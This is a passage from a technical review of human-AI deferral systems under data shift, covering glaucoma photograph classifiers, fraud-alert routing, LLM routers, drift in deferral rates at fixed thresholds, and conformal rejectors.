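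On the Indian photographs, the AU-ROC was 0.94 with no referrals, 0.91 when the system referred half of the photographs, and 0.82 when it referred 70%. Accuracy, by contrast, was 86% without referral and averaged 90% over all referral rates, so the referrals were still better than random ones. On American photographs, both measures improved.

More elaborate models did not solve the problem. A vision transformer pretrained partly on unlabelled photographs from both countries had an AUROC that started at 0.95 but averaged only 0.82 over all referral rates. Its accuracy barely rose, from 89% to an average of 90%. Measuring uncertainty with MC dropout did not prevent the fall in AUROC either.

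Srivastava and colleagues found the cause in the networks' errors. The networks were usually unsure when they missed a diseased eye, but they were very confident in many of their false alarms. This can lower the AUROC while accuracy improves, as an invented example shows. Among 500 healthy and 500 diseased eyes, a classifier misses 80 diseased eyes with low confidence and raises 20 false alarms with very high confidence. It refers 700 photographs, including all 80 misses, and keeps those of 200 diseased and 100 healthy eyes.

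| | No referral | 700 referred |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among kept photographs | 100 | 20 |
| Accuracy on kept photographs | 90% | 93% |
| False alarms among kept healthy eyes | 4% | 20% |
| AUROC, if the false alarms score highest of all | at most 0.96 | 0.80 |

The referrals include four fifths of the errors, but no threshold on this confidence score will include the rest without referring nearly every case. Srivastava and colleagues combined other training and referral methods, which typically improved performance by about 10%. Some of these methods need unlabelled images from the new site, which a clinic would have to collect first.

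### How much joint training adds

None of the retinal models had been trained with an option to abstain, so confident mistakes on unfamiliar images also occur without joint training. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, the average error of ordinary networks using softmax confidence also rose, by 13.3 points at the new hospital, 16.7 points on new subtypes and 8.7 points on corrupted images, but by less than one point at new wildlife locations. With Deep Gamblers, the increase at the new hospital was 8.1 points larger, though the training settings are at least as plausible a cause as the loss. The other three increases differed from those of the ordinary networks by two points or less, and not all were larger.

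The clearer drawback of joint training appears before the data change. A network's abstention output can be much worse than its softmax confidence at choosing which cases to abstain on, as it was for Deep Gamblers on ImageNet-100. A system that relies on such an output will make avoidable mistakes at its original site too, and a clinic that measured performance only after moving the system to a new site could easily blame that site for them.

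These results apply most directly to deferral systems trained with a constant cost, such as the one-stage glaucoma system. They provide no evidence about errors in estimating which cases an expert gets right.

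## Deferral rules trained separately from the classifier

The glaucoma study gives little support for the idea that training the deferral rule separately would fix misrouting, because noise harmed its two-stage system more than its jointly trained one. But neither system had any information about the doctor's errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, a master's thesis from Lisbon on bank fraud, Pearson (2024) tested separately trained rules that do estimate how often each expert is right.

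### Fraud alerts with altered records

Pearson used a million artificial bank account applications modelled on real ones. Over five months, a screening model flagged about 29,000 of them, 12% of which were fraudulent. The deferral systems handled only these alerts. Pearson trained them on the first three months, tuned them on the fourth and tested them on the fifth. A missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.056, so one missed fraud was as bad as about 18 wrong rejections.

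Pearson altered a fifth of the test records to imitate a shift. In the high-noise version, each numerical feature received a random error with twice the feature's spread, and each categorical feature had a 50% chance of changing. In the low-noise version, the error had the same spread as the feature, and the chance of a change was 30%.

The learned system used the one-vs-all loss, which is a sum of separate terms for the classifier and for each expert. If all the terms share one neural network, minimising the sum trains everything together. Pearson instead fitted a separate set of decision trees for each term, so minimising the sum was the same as minimising each term alone. The main experiment had five experts, each of whom had labelled a fifth of the training records.

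Every system had to send exactly 40% of the alerts to the experts, divided equally among them. The learned system chose the assignment that maximized the sum of the estimated probabilities of a correct answer. Because the deferral rate was fixed, it could defer the wrong cases but not too many or too few.

Each simulated expert started from the true label and gave the wrong answer with a probability that depended on the record's features and the screening model's score. Pearson doesn't say explicitly whether altering a record changed this probability. It probably did, because the formula uses the record's features and Pearson notes that noise affected the classifier more than the experts. But the simulated experts still started from the true label, however scrambled the record was, while a real fraud analyst who saw only the scrambled record would have lost much of the evidence. The experiment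 therefore favours deferring altered records.

The table shows the average cost per 100 alerts. Novelty rejection defers the records that look least like the training data, regardless of the experts' individual strengths. The last two rows add Pearson's repairs to learned deferral.

| | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | 5.70 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Learned deferral | 5.55 | 5.84 | 5.89 |
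| Novelty rejection | 5.39 | 5.71 | 5.75 |
| Learned deferral with density scaling | 5.17 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Learned deferral with a conformal filter | 5.18 | 5.25 | 4.83 |

Separate training did not prevent misrouting. Under high noise, learned deferral's cost was only 3% lower than random deferral's. The difference was 0.19, barely more than the 0.15 under low noise. The conformal filter's advantage over random deferral grew from 0.52 to 1.25 between low and high noise, so the learned rule missed much of the possible reduction in cost. On heavily altered records, the classifier's AU-ROC was 0.50, no better than guessing, compared with 0.68 on unaltered ones. Its average calibration error rose from 5.6% to 36.2%, so its confidence no longer indicated which cases it could handle.

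At a deferral rate of 20%, the experts had just enough time to review every altered record. But when the experts had labelled all the training records, learned deferral had a higher cost than random deferral in 12 of the 15 combinations of noise type and team size in Pearson's tables. Most of the differences were about 0.1 or less, so the learned rule did roughly as well as random deferral. More surprisingly, the cost was lower in all 15 combinations when each expert labelled only a fortieth of the training records.

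The way the system fills its quota may explain part of this. Its estimates of who will be right give more weight to costly errors, but it weights all alerts equally when allocating experts' time. An alert with a 30% chance of fraud has an average of 0.34 at stake, while one with a 5% chance has 0.10, so the same increase in the chance of a correct answer saves about three times as much on the first alert.

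This flaw would also raise costs on unaltered records. Pearson does not report costs for a completely unaltered test set, so the experiment cannot show how much of learned deferral's weakness came from the noise.

### When novelty is the better guide

Pearson reports that novelty rejection beat learned deferral in 78% of the medium- and high-noise settings. The published tables show a similar 72 of 96, or 75%, with one tie. Novelty rejection won all 48 comparisons at deferral rates of 20% and 30%, but only 24 of the 48 at 40% and 50%. This is probably because only a fifth of the records were altered. Once those have gone to the experts, novelty is little help in choosing which ordinary records to defer, whereas estimates of each expert's strengths can still be useful. With milder noise and deferral rates of 40% or 50%, learned deferral won 94% of the comparisons.

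Small differences between novelty rejection and learned deferral mean little, because their order reversed between two sets of results for the same setting. Novelty rejection had the lower cost in the low-noise results above (5.39 compared with 5.55), but learned deferral did in the second set (5.26 compared with 5.42). Both of Pearson's repairs had lower costs than learned deferral in both sets.

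### Scaling confidence by familiarity

The first repair, density scaling, makes the system less confident about unfamiliar records. It is meant for rejectors whose outputs become more extreme as inputs move away from the training data.

A small neural network first condenses each record into 50 numbers. A second model learns how common different combinations of these numbers were in the training data and gives each new record a familiarity score $d(x)$ between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the classifier's raw output $g(x)$ by this score before turning it into a probability:

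$$P(\text{fraud}\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(d(x)\,g(x)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A familiar record keeps nearly its original probability, while a very unfamiliar one gets a probability close to 50%.

Experts need different treatment, because a person may cope well with a record unlike any in the training data. For these records, Pearson moves the estimate towards the expert's average accuracy $\bar a_j$ on the training data. If $g_j(x)$ is the raw output of the model that predicts whether expert $j$ will be right, the new estimate is

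$$\sigma\bigl(d(x)\,g_j(x)+(1-d(x))\,\sigma^{-1}(\bar a_j)\bigr).$$

Suppose the classifier is 90% confident about a case, and the system estimates that an expert has a 70% chance of being right. Without scaling, the classifier keeps the case. With scaling, if the familiarity score is 0.1 and the expert's average accuracy is 80%, the classifier's confidence drops to 55% and the expert's estimated chance of being right rises to 79%, so deferring looks better.

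This repair worked much better for the estimates about experts than for the classifier. With scaling, the system's predictions of which expert answers would be right were about as good on the noisy test sets as without noise. But the classifier's calibration error on heavily altered records fell only from 36.2% to 30.1%. On unaltered records it rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, because the score also marks down legitimate records at the edges of the training data.

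Routing improved with scaling even though overall calibration did not. Under high noise at 40% deferral, the scaled system cost 7% less than the unscaled one. The average calibration error of the system's estimates for whoever handled each case was 4.70% with scaling and 4.49% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

### Filtering out unfamiliar records

The second repair removes the classifier from the decision when a record looks too unfamiliar. It uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of plausible labels using cut-offs calculated from separate calibration data.

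Pearson estimates how common each kind of record is (its density) among frauds and, separately, among honest applications. Pearson then uses the fourth month of alerts to set a cut-off for each class. If the error level $\alpha$ is 2%, the cut-off for fraud is the density below which 2% of that month's known frauds fall, and the cut-off for honest applications works the same way. If a new record passes neither cut-off, its set of plausible labels is empty and it has to go to an expert. For these records, the system rates the experts by their average accuracy. It uses ordinary learned deferral for records that pass one or both cut-offs.

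The error level also provides a check for drift. If the new records resemble the calibration records, no more than about 2% of them should have an empty set at $\alpha=2\%$. Under high noise, about 17% did, close to the 20% of records that Pearson had altered. The system chooses $\alpha$ and the assignments together for each batch of alerts, so that the forced deferrals fit the experts' capacity. When a batch contains more doubtful records than expected, the system also gives less weight to its estimates for them.

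The filter reduced the cost of learned deferral by 18% under high noise, more than twice as much as density scaling did. Pearson attributes the difference to scaling being unable to push the classifier's estimated chance of being right below 50% when there are only two labels. A familiar record can then take an altered record's place with an expert because the expert's advantage over the classifier seems larger on the familiar one. That would be the right choice if the estimates were accurate, but the classifier's estimates on altered records were still badly wrong, and the filter avoids relying on them.

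The filter can do this only if it recognises the altered records. At 40% deferral under low noise, 3.2% of records had an empty set, so the filter missed at least five sixths of the altered ones. When Pearson changed only the categorical features, 1.4% did. Neither repair would detect fraudsters who changed their methods but submitted applications that looked ordinary in every recorded feature, because the change would be in the relation between record and label.

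If the test month had the usual 12% fraud rate, the simple rule of rejecting every flagged application would cost about 4.9 per 100, because it would miss no frauds and wrongly reject 88 customers at 0.056 each. Only one result in the table is lower, the filter's 4.83 under high noise. The experiment shows that a check for unfamiliar records can improve routing, but it gives a bank little reason to use any of these systems.

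### A separate rule that did better than confidence

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* provides earlier evidence for separately trained rules. It compares them with confidence thresholding when a small image classifier can pass cases to a larger one, which acts as the expert. Both networks are fixed, so only the deferral rule is learned.

A confidence threshold gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and deferral if ranking cases by the small network's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the larger network's. The orders match, for instance, if the larger network is equally reliable on every case. They can differ if the larger network is especially good at certain cases, or if a shift in the data affects the two networks differently.

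The experiment changed how often each class occurred between training and test. In its most extreme version, 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had 500 training images each and the other 75 had only 50. The rare classes made up 23% of the training images but 75% of the test images, where every class was equally common. The probability of a label given the image changes too, so this is not covariate shift. If an image looks equally typical of a common class and a rare one, and no other class is plausible, the common class has a probability of 91% in the training data, where it is ten times as frequent, and 50% in the test data. A small network that learned the training probabilities perfectly would be much too confident in the common class at test time.

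The learned rule was a very small network whose inputs were the classifier's highest probabilities, its predicted class and a measure of how evenly its probabilities were spread. For each image, the network was trained to predict the effect of deferral that Palomba and colleagues measure (+1, −1 or 0), so it learned directly which deferrals would help.

The learned rule had little or no advantage over a confidence threshold when class frequencies did not change. Its advantage was clear when half or three quarters of the classes were rare in training. The larger network performed better on rare classes, and the rule learned to defer images from those classes. The paper shows the gain in plots of accuracy against deferral rate but does not quantify it.

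However, the rule may have had an important advantage because it may already have learned from the new mix of classes. It was trained on 5,000 held-out images, and the paper does not say whether their class frequencies matched the training data or the test data. The images probably came from the balanced test collection, since CIFAR-100 provides only 500 training images per class and the common classes apparently used all of them. If so, the result shows the benefit of adapting a rule to changed data, not that an old rule still works after the data change.

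The paper's own theory also gives no protection against a shift. Let $g^*(x)$ be the true difference between the two networks' chances of being right, and $\hat g(x)$ the rule's estimate of it. Let $R$ be the error rate of the whole system plus the cost of deferring, $\hat r$ the learned rule and $r^*$ the best possible one. Then

$$R(\hat r)-R(r^*)\;\le\;2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat g(x)-g^*(x))^2\bigr]}.$$

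The average on the right depends on which inputs occur. Suppose the estimate is off by 0.05 on familiar images and by 0.5 on unfamiliar ones. If 5% of the images are unfamiliar, the learned rule is at most 24 percentage points worse than the best one. If half are unfamiliar, the limit rises to 71 points, even though the rule and the networks are the same. The actual loss could be much smaller in both cases.

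A separately trained rule can fail even without a shift in the data. In another experiment, the larger network had trained on all the dog images in ImageNet but only 8% of the others. This made it hard to predict where the larger network would do better. The learned rule severely overfitted its training images and did not generalise to the test images, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

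### Choosing a language model for an unseen task

Language-model routers are a more recent form of separately trained deferral. A router chooses which of several language models should answer a prompt, usually to avoid paying for an expensive model when a cheaper one would do. The models are already trained, so the router resembles a second-stage rejector with several experts. It has the same problem of estimating which expert will be right on an unfamiliar input, although its experts are models rather than people.

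Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, trained routers on five tasks, including school mathematics and factual questions, and tested them on new prompts from those tasks and on three tasks not used in training. They compared their router, BaRP, with two earlier ones. RouterDC learns from comparisons of how well models answer each prompt, and GraphRouter learns from a graph that links prompts, tasks and models. The scores below are averages out of 100, and the costs are averages over all eight tasks.

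| | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the smallest model | 34.54 | 29.14 | $0.05 |
| Always the largest model | 70.87 | 64.50 | $3.29 |
| RouterDC | 63.68 | 44.55 | $0.79 |
| GraphRouter | 65.42 | 52.45 | $0.94 |
| BaRP | 73.57 | 66.08 | $0.47 |

Both earlier routers scored lower than the largest model even on familiar tasks, partly because they spent less. On unseen tasks, RouterDC's deficit grew from 7 points to 20 and GraphRouter's from 5 to 12. Saving money cannot explain all of this increase, because on HotpotQA, an unseen set of factual questions, always using the smallest and cheapest model would have scored 27.5, higher than both RouterDC (25.0) and GraphRouter (22.2).

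BaRP did better despite training on less information. For each training prompt, it received only the score and cost of the model it had chosen, much as a clinic learns the doctor's answer only for deferred cases. Training made it more likely to repeat choices that earned an above-average reward, while an extra term in its loss kept it trying different models. It also received a setting for how much quality should count relative to cost. BaRP differs from the other routers in several ways, and the comparison does not show which difference made it more robust.

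BaRP's lead over the largest model on unseen tasks comes entirely from HotpotQA, where it scored 46.3 to the larger model's 40.9. It was slightly behind on the other two tasks. HotpotQA resembles Natural Questions, the training task on which BaRP had its largest lead. Both consist of factual questions. BaRP may therefore have done well on unseen tasks partly because one of them was similar to a task it had trained on.

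### Why routers pick the wrong model

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026). They used two large collections of prompts: RouterBench, which combines seven existing datasets, and SPROUT, which combines six. They held out each dataset in turn and trained routers on the others. They scored the routers by the average quality of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for cost, and averaged the scores over 13 penalty levels.

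One of the simplest routers looks up the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to the new prompt and picks the model that did best on them. On familiar datasets, it matched or beat many more elaborate routers. On held-out datasets, it scored 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT. Always using the model that did best on the training datasets scored 0.6618 and 0.7575, so choosing a model for each prompt brought no benefit.

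More than 95% of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbours came from its own dataset when that dataset was part of the training data. When Torti and colleagues removed that dataset, a single other dataset supplied about 80% of the neighbours on average. The other dataset was usually similar in topic or wording, but it was rarely the one that best predicted which model would do well on the new prompts. The router had learned a shortcut of the same type as deferring every photograph from a portable camera. It sent prompts with similar meanings to the same model, which was reliable only as long as similar meaning also indicated the same kind of task.

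Torti and colleagues then changed only how the prompts were represented. They replaced the representation of meaning with the internal state of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after it had read the prompt but before it answered. The table compares the two representations on held-out datasets. Ridge regression is a simple linear method. Family Adaptation, a new method from the paper, estimates how strongly a prompt resembles each training dataset, then averages the models' results over those datasets, giving more weight to the closer matches.

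| | RouterBench, meaning | RouterBench, internal state | SPROUT, meaning | SPROUT, internal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest prompts | 0.6615 | 0.7007 | 0.7529 | 0.7731 |
| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |

All three routers in the table improved with the new representation, and all then beat the best single model on both collections. Ridge regression and Family Adaptation had already beaten it on both with the old representation, so routers do not always fail on unseen tasks. Torti and colleagues chose which layer of the language model to use after exploring RouterBench, which may have inflated the results there, so the smaller gains on SPROUT are better evidence.

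With internal states, a prompt's neighbours were more likely to require the same answer format, such as multiple choice, but this did not fully explain the improvement. The nearest-prompt router used the same lookup rule with both representations, so its gain came from the features. A deferral rule trained on a classifier's outputs or internal features also depends on them, and training it separately cannot restore information that those features have lost.

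## What happens to the deferral rate when the data change

A deferral rule can rank cases perfectly and still send the wrong number of them to the expert. Suppose a classifier gets 150 of 1,000 photographs wrong, and those 150 have the highest deferral scores. If the cut-off is so high that the system defers only 90 photographs, the other 60 errors don't reach the expert.

Most experiments on changed data leave this problem out because they compare systems at equal deferral rates, as Wundram and Baumgartner did, or force every system to defer a fixed share of cases, as Pearson did with the fraud alerts. But a clinic that sets up its system on old data and doesn't adjust it gets whatever deferral rate the new data produce.

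### How developers set the rate

One way to control the rate is to put a deferral cost in the training loss. In the form that Soen and colleagues use, training minimises

$$\text{expected loss of the whole system}\;+\;c\,\mathbb{P}(r(X)=1).$$

Madras and colleagues had already described an optional penalty of this kind in 2017. With a penalty of $c$, the best rule defers a case whenever deferring would reduce the expected loss by at least $c$, however many cases meet that condition. In the earlier example of hazy photographs, the doctor's lead on those pictures is 0.15. Any positive penalty below that leaves the best rule unchanged, so the deferral rate still rises with the share of hazy photographs.

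Both learned systems in the glaucoma study had to be retrained for each cost tried, so finding a cost that gives a particular deferral rate can take many training runs. Soen and colleagues instead train a scorer once and change the rate by moving a threshold on its scores.

Developers usually choose such a threshold on validation data, either to match a workload or to meet an accuracy target. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes a 2023 simulation by Dahlblom that took the first approach, with a threshold chosen in advance to exclude about half of all examinations from human reading. To meet an accuracy target, developers might choose the threshold at which the system still catches 97% of the cancers in the validation data, and accept the resulting workload. Either way, the threshold gives the intended result only while new scores are distributed like the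 validation scores.

### A fixed threshold with shifted scores

Suppose the deferral scores on the validation data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 0.84 then defers the 20% of cases with the highest scores. The table shows the share of cases that the same threshold defers if the distribution of scores changes.

| Scores on the new data | Share deferred | Deferred per 1,000 cases |
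|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20% | 200 |
| Mean falls by 0.5 | 9% | 90 |
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 37% | 367 |
| Same mean, standard deviation doubles | 34% | 337 |

Suppose first that only the scores have changed, so the cases keep their order and are no harder than before. When the mean falls, the system keeps 110 cases that it would previously have deferred. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of them and the doctor would have been wrong on 10%, the system makes 33 errors on these cases instead of 11. The doctor's workload falls by more than half, which a clinic could easily mistake for an improvement.

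When the mean rises, the doctor receives 167 more cases, an increase of 84%. The classifier used to keep these cases, so it may be better at them than the doctor. If the classifier is wrong on 4% of them and the doctor on 10%, sending them to the doctor raises the number of errors on them from about 7 to 17. If the doctor has time for only 200 cases, the other 167 have to wait or go back to the classifier.

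The shift needed for such a jump is smaller when the scores are closer together, and it can be tiny when they are as close as the Bayesian network's were in the glaucoma study. If their standard deviation is 0.0001, a shift of 0.00005 has the same effect as the shift of 0.5 in the example.

The clinic can restore the old rate using only the scores of a batch of new cases, without any new diagnoses. If the mean has fallen by 0.5, a threshold of 0.34 again defers 20%. But a new threshold does not repair a poor ranking, and 20% may no longer be the right rate. If half of the photographs are now hazy, the best rule defers 50% and reaches 90% accuracy. Holding the rate at 20% leaves 30 hazy photographs in every 100 with the classifier, which is 15 points less accurate on them than the doctor, so system accuracy is 85.5%.

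### A rate that moved the wrong way

In the glaucoma study, lowering the penalty for deferral sometimes made the one-stage system defer less on corrupted photographs, when it should have made the system defer more. Wundram and Baumgartner observed this reversal at high deferral rates. It did not occur in the two-stage system.

A reversal like this can happen in the one-stage system because each cost belongs to a separately trained network, and the networks can respond to noise differently. The network with the higher cost might defer 60% of clean photographs and 65% of noisy ones, while the network with the lower cost defers 70% and 55%. A clinic that retrained its system with a lower cost to get more deferrals could then get fewer. Lowering a threshold on a single network's scores cannot cause a reversal, because every case above the old threshold is also above the new one. Developers could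 therefore avoid the problem by training one network and moving a threshold on its deferral margin, but that threshold would still be subject to the drift in the example.

The experiment tested only ten costs per method, too few to separate the effect of the cost from chance differences between training runs. Wundram and Baumgartner also do not report how much any one model's deferral rate changed between clean and corrupted photographs, which a clinic would need to know.

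### Rates measured at fixed settings

Papers on learning to defer rarely report how the deferral rate changes when the data change. The prostate study by Tian and colleagues comes closest. Its deferral rates roughly halved at new centres, but the systems tested there had also trained on different patients. Better measurements come from medical systems that use a fixed threshold instead of a learned rejector.

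The most reassuring results come from breast screening. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that dismisses mammograms it classifies as normal with high confidence and refers uncertain ones to a radiologist. The researchers set its thresholds on validation data from six German screening sites and did not change them afterward. In the main configuration, the system correctly dismissed 60.7% of examinations at those sites and 63.0% at two new ones. With three other dismissal thresholds, the share was also higher at the new sites, by 2.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

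If the scores were normally distributed, changes of this size would correspond to a shift of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The new sites belonged to the same national programme, and the training data covered every machine manufacturer in the test. Leibig and colleagues also weighted both test sets to match the national mix of examinations, which removes one source of drift. The result shows that a fixed threshold can still work at similar sites after training on a very large and varied dataset.

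Results for chest X-rays are much less stable. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a system for detecting abnormal X-rays whose specificity, the share of normal images it correctly passes, ranged from 56.6% to 100% across five datasets at one fixed threshold. If a hospital sent every flagged image to a radiologist, the radiologist would receive none of the normal images in one dataset and 43% of them in another.

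A fixed threshold can also fail over time within the same hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from a widely used commercial model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An alert is not a deferral, but it also takes up people's time. In the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model flagged 9% or 10% of patients each day. Three weeks after the first cases, it flagged 21%. Compared with three weeks before the first cases, there were 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts, up from 953 to 1,363 a day. If scores are normally distributed, a rise from 9% to 21% corresponds to a shift of about half a standard deviation, as in the example above.

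This does not prove that the alerts were wrong. The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. But staff had to deal with the alerts either way, and the University of Michigan switched them off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

### A steady rate can also be wrong

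The deferral rate should sometimes change even if the inputs do not. In one experiment, Mou and colleagues tested systems that read chest X-rays alongside a simulated radiologist who tires during each working day and partly recovers after breaks. They based the fatigue pattern on a study of real radiologists but exaggerated it to make differences between the methods visible. A standard deferral system deferred at an almost constant rate because it received only the images and no information about the radiologist's fatigue.

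The adapted system also uses the time and whether the radiologist's recent answers were correct. It deferred less as the radiologist tired, and the whole system's average AU-ROC rose from 0.792 to 0.836. A clinic that monitors only the deferral rate would see nothing unusual in the standard system.

The adapted system learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system cannot detect the expert's recovery if it rarely defers. A shift in the data that lowers the deferral rate could make this worse. In the example with normal scores, the number of expert answers per 1,000 cases falls from 200 to 90, so there is less evidence to show whether the system should defer more.

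### A rejector that can be unsure

An ordinary rejector has to choose between keeping and deferring a case even when it has little basis for the choice. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, let it return a set containing one or both options instead. If the set contains one option, the system follows it. If it contains both, the choice is uncertain, and the system can treat the case with more caution. In a 2024 workshop version, Fang and Nalisnick tested two ways of doing this, abstention and consensus prediction, on CIFAR-10. Consensus prediction uses both the classifier and the expert, so it adds to the expert's workload.

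Conformal prediction determines how large these sets must be. Applied to a rejector, the usual method would start with calibration cases that were not used in training and whose right choice is known. Each case gets a score, which is higher the less the rejector's estimates favor the right choice. With 99 calibration cases and a permitted error level $\alpha$ of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the set includes every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

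If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and the right choice is then in the set. In Nalisnick's lecture slides, *Learning to Defer to One, Multiple, or a Population of Expert(s)*, the guarantee for choosing among several experts has the same form:

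$$\mathbb{P}\bigl(j^*\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $j^*$ is the best expert and $C(x)$ is the set.

The guarantee is an average over cases, so the sets can be right more often than the guaranteed rate on clear photographs and less often on hazy ones. It also does not limit how often the rejector returns both options. A rejector that always returned both would satisfy the guarantee but give no help with routing. The guarantee therefore does not keep the deferral rate or the expert's workload constant.

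The argument about the 100 places requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases from one source meet this condition, but cases from a new camera generally do not. If the scores of the right choices follow a standard normal distribution, a cut-off of 1.28 produces sets that contain the right choice 90% of the time. If the mean score rises by 0.5 on the new data, that rate falls to 78%.

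*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) states the same condition for a conformal method that needs no trained rejector. The method keeps a case if the classifier's set of plausible labels has exactly one label, and otherwise picks an expert. On unfamiliar inputs, a confidently wrong classifier could still produce a one-label set, and the method would keep the case.

The abstract of Fang and Nalisnick's 2026 paper describes experiments on tasks from image classification to hate speech detection but mentions no test on shifted data. The closest is Pearson's test of a conformal filter for unfamiliar fraud records. The filter improved deferral under heavy noise but does not estimate whether the rejector's choice is right.

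### What reweighting would require

Statisticians can restore the conformal guarantee under a known covariate shift by giving each calibration case the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

which measures how much more common such an input is in the new data. The cut-off then comes from the weighted scores, with an allowance for the weight of the new case. If hazy photographs increase from 20% to 50%, each hazy calibration photograph gets a weight of 2.5 and each clear one a weight of 0.625.

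Uneven weights reduce the effective number of cases, commonly measured as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. In this example, 1,000 calibration photographs are equivalent to about 640 equally weighted ones. If hazy photographs had made up only 1% of the old data, the same 1,000 would be equivalent to about 40, because ten photographs would carry half of the total weight.

The clinic would also have to estimate the weights, usually by training a second classifier to tell old photographs from new ones. The new photographs don't need diagnoses for this. The method works only if the old data include every kind of photograph in the new data. If a new camera produces pictures unlike any of the old ones, the second classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly, and no weighting of the old photographs can represent the new ones.

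Even with correct weights, the guarantee holds only if, for any given input, the label probabilities and the expert's accuracy stay the same. A new camera that makes healthy optic nerves look paler would violate this condition, and so would a doctor who reads the new pictures less accurately. The clinic would then need new calibration cases, each with both a diagnosis and a doctor's answer.

The density ratio in Soen and colleagues' method does not provide this correction, despite the similar name. It compares two reweighted versions of the same data, one favouring cases the classifier handles well and the other cases the expert handles well. The frequency of each input cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio contains no information about which inputs have become more common.
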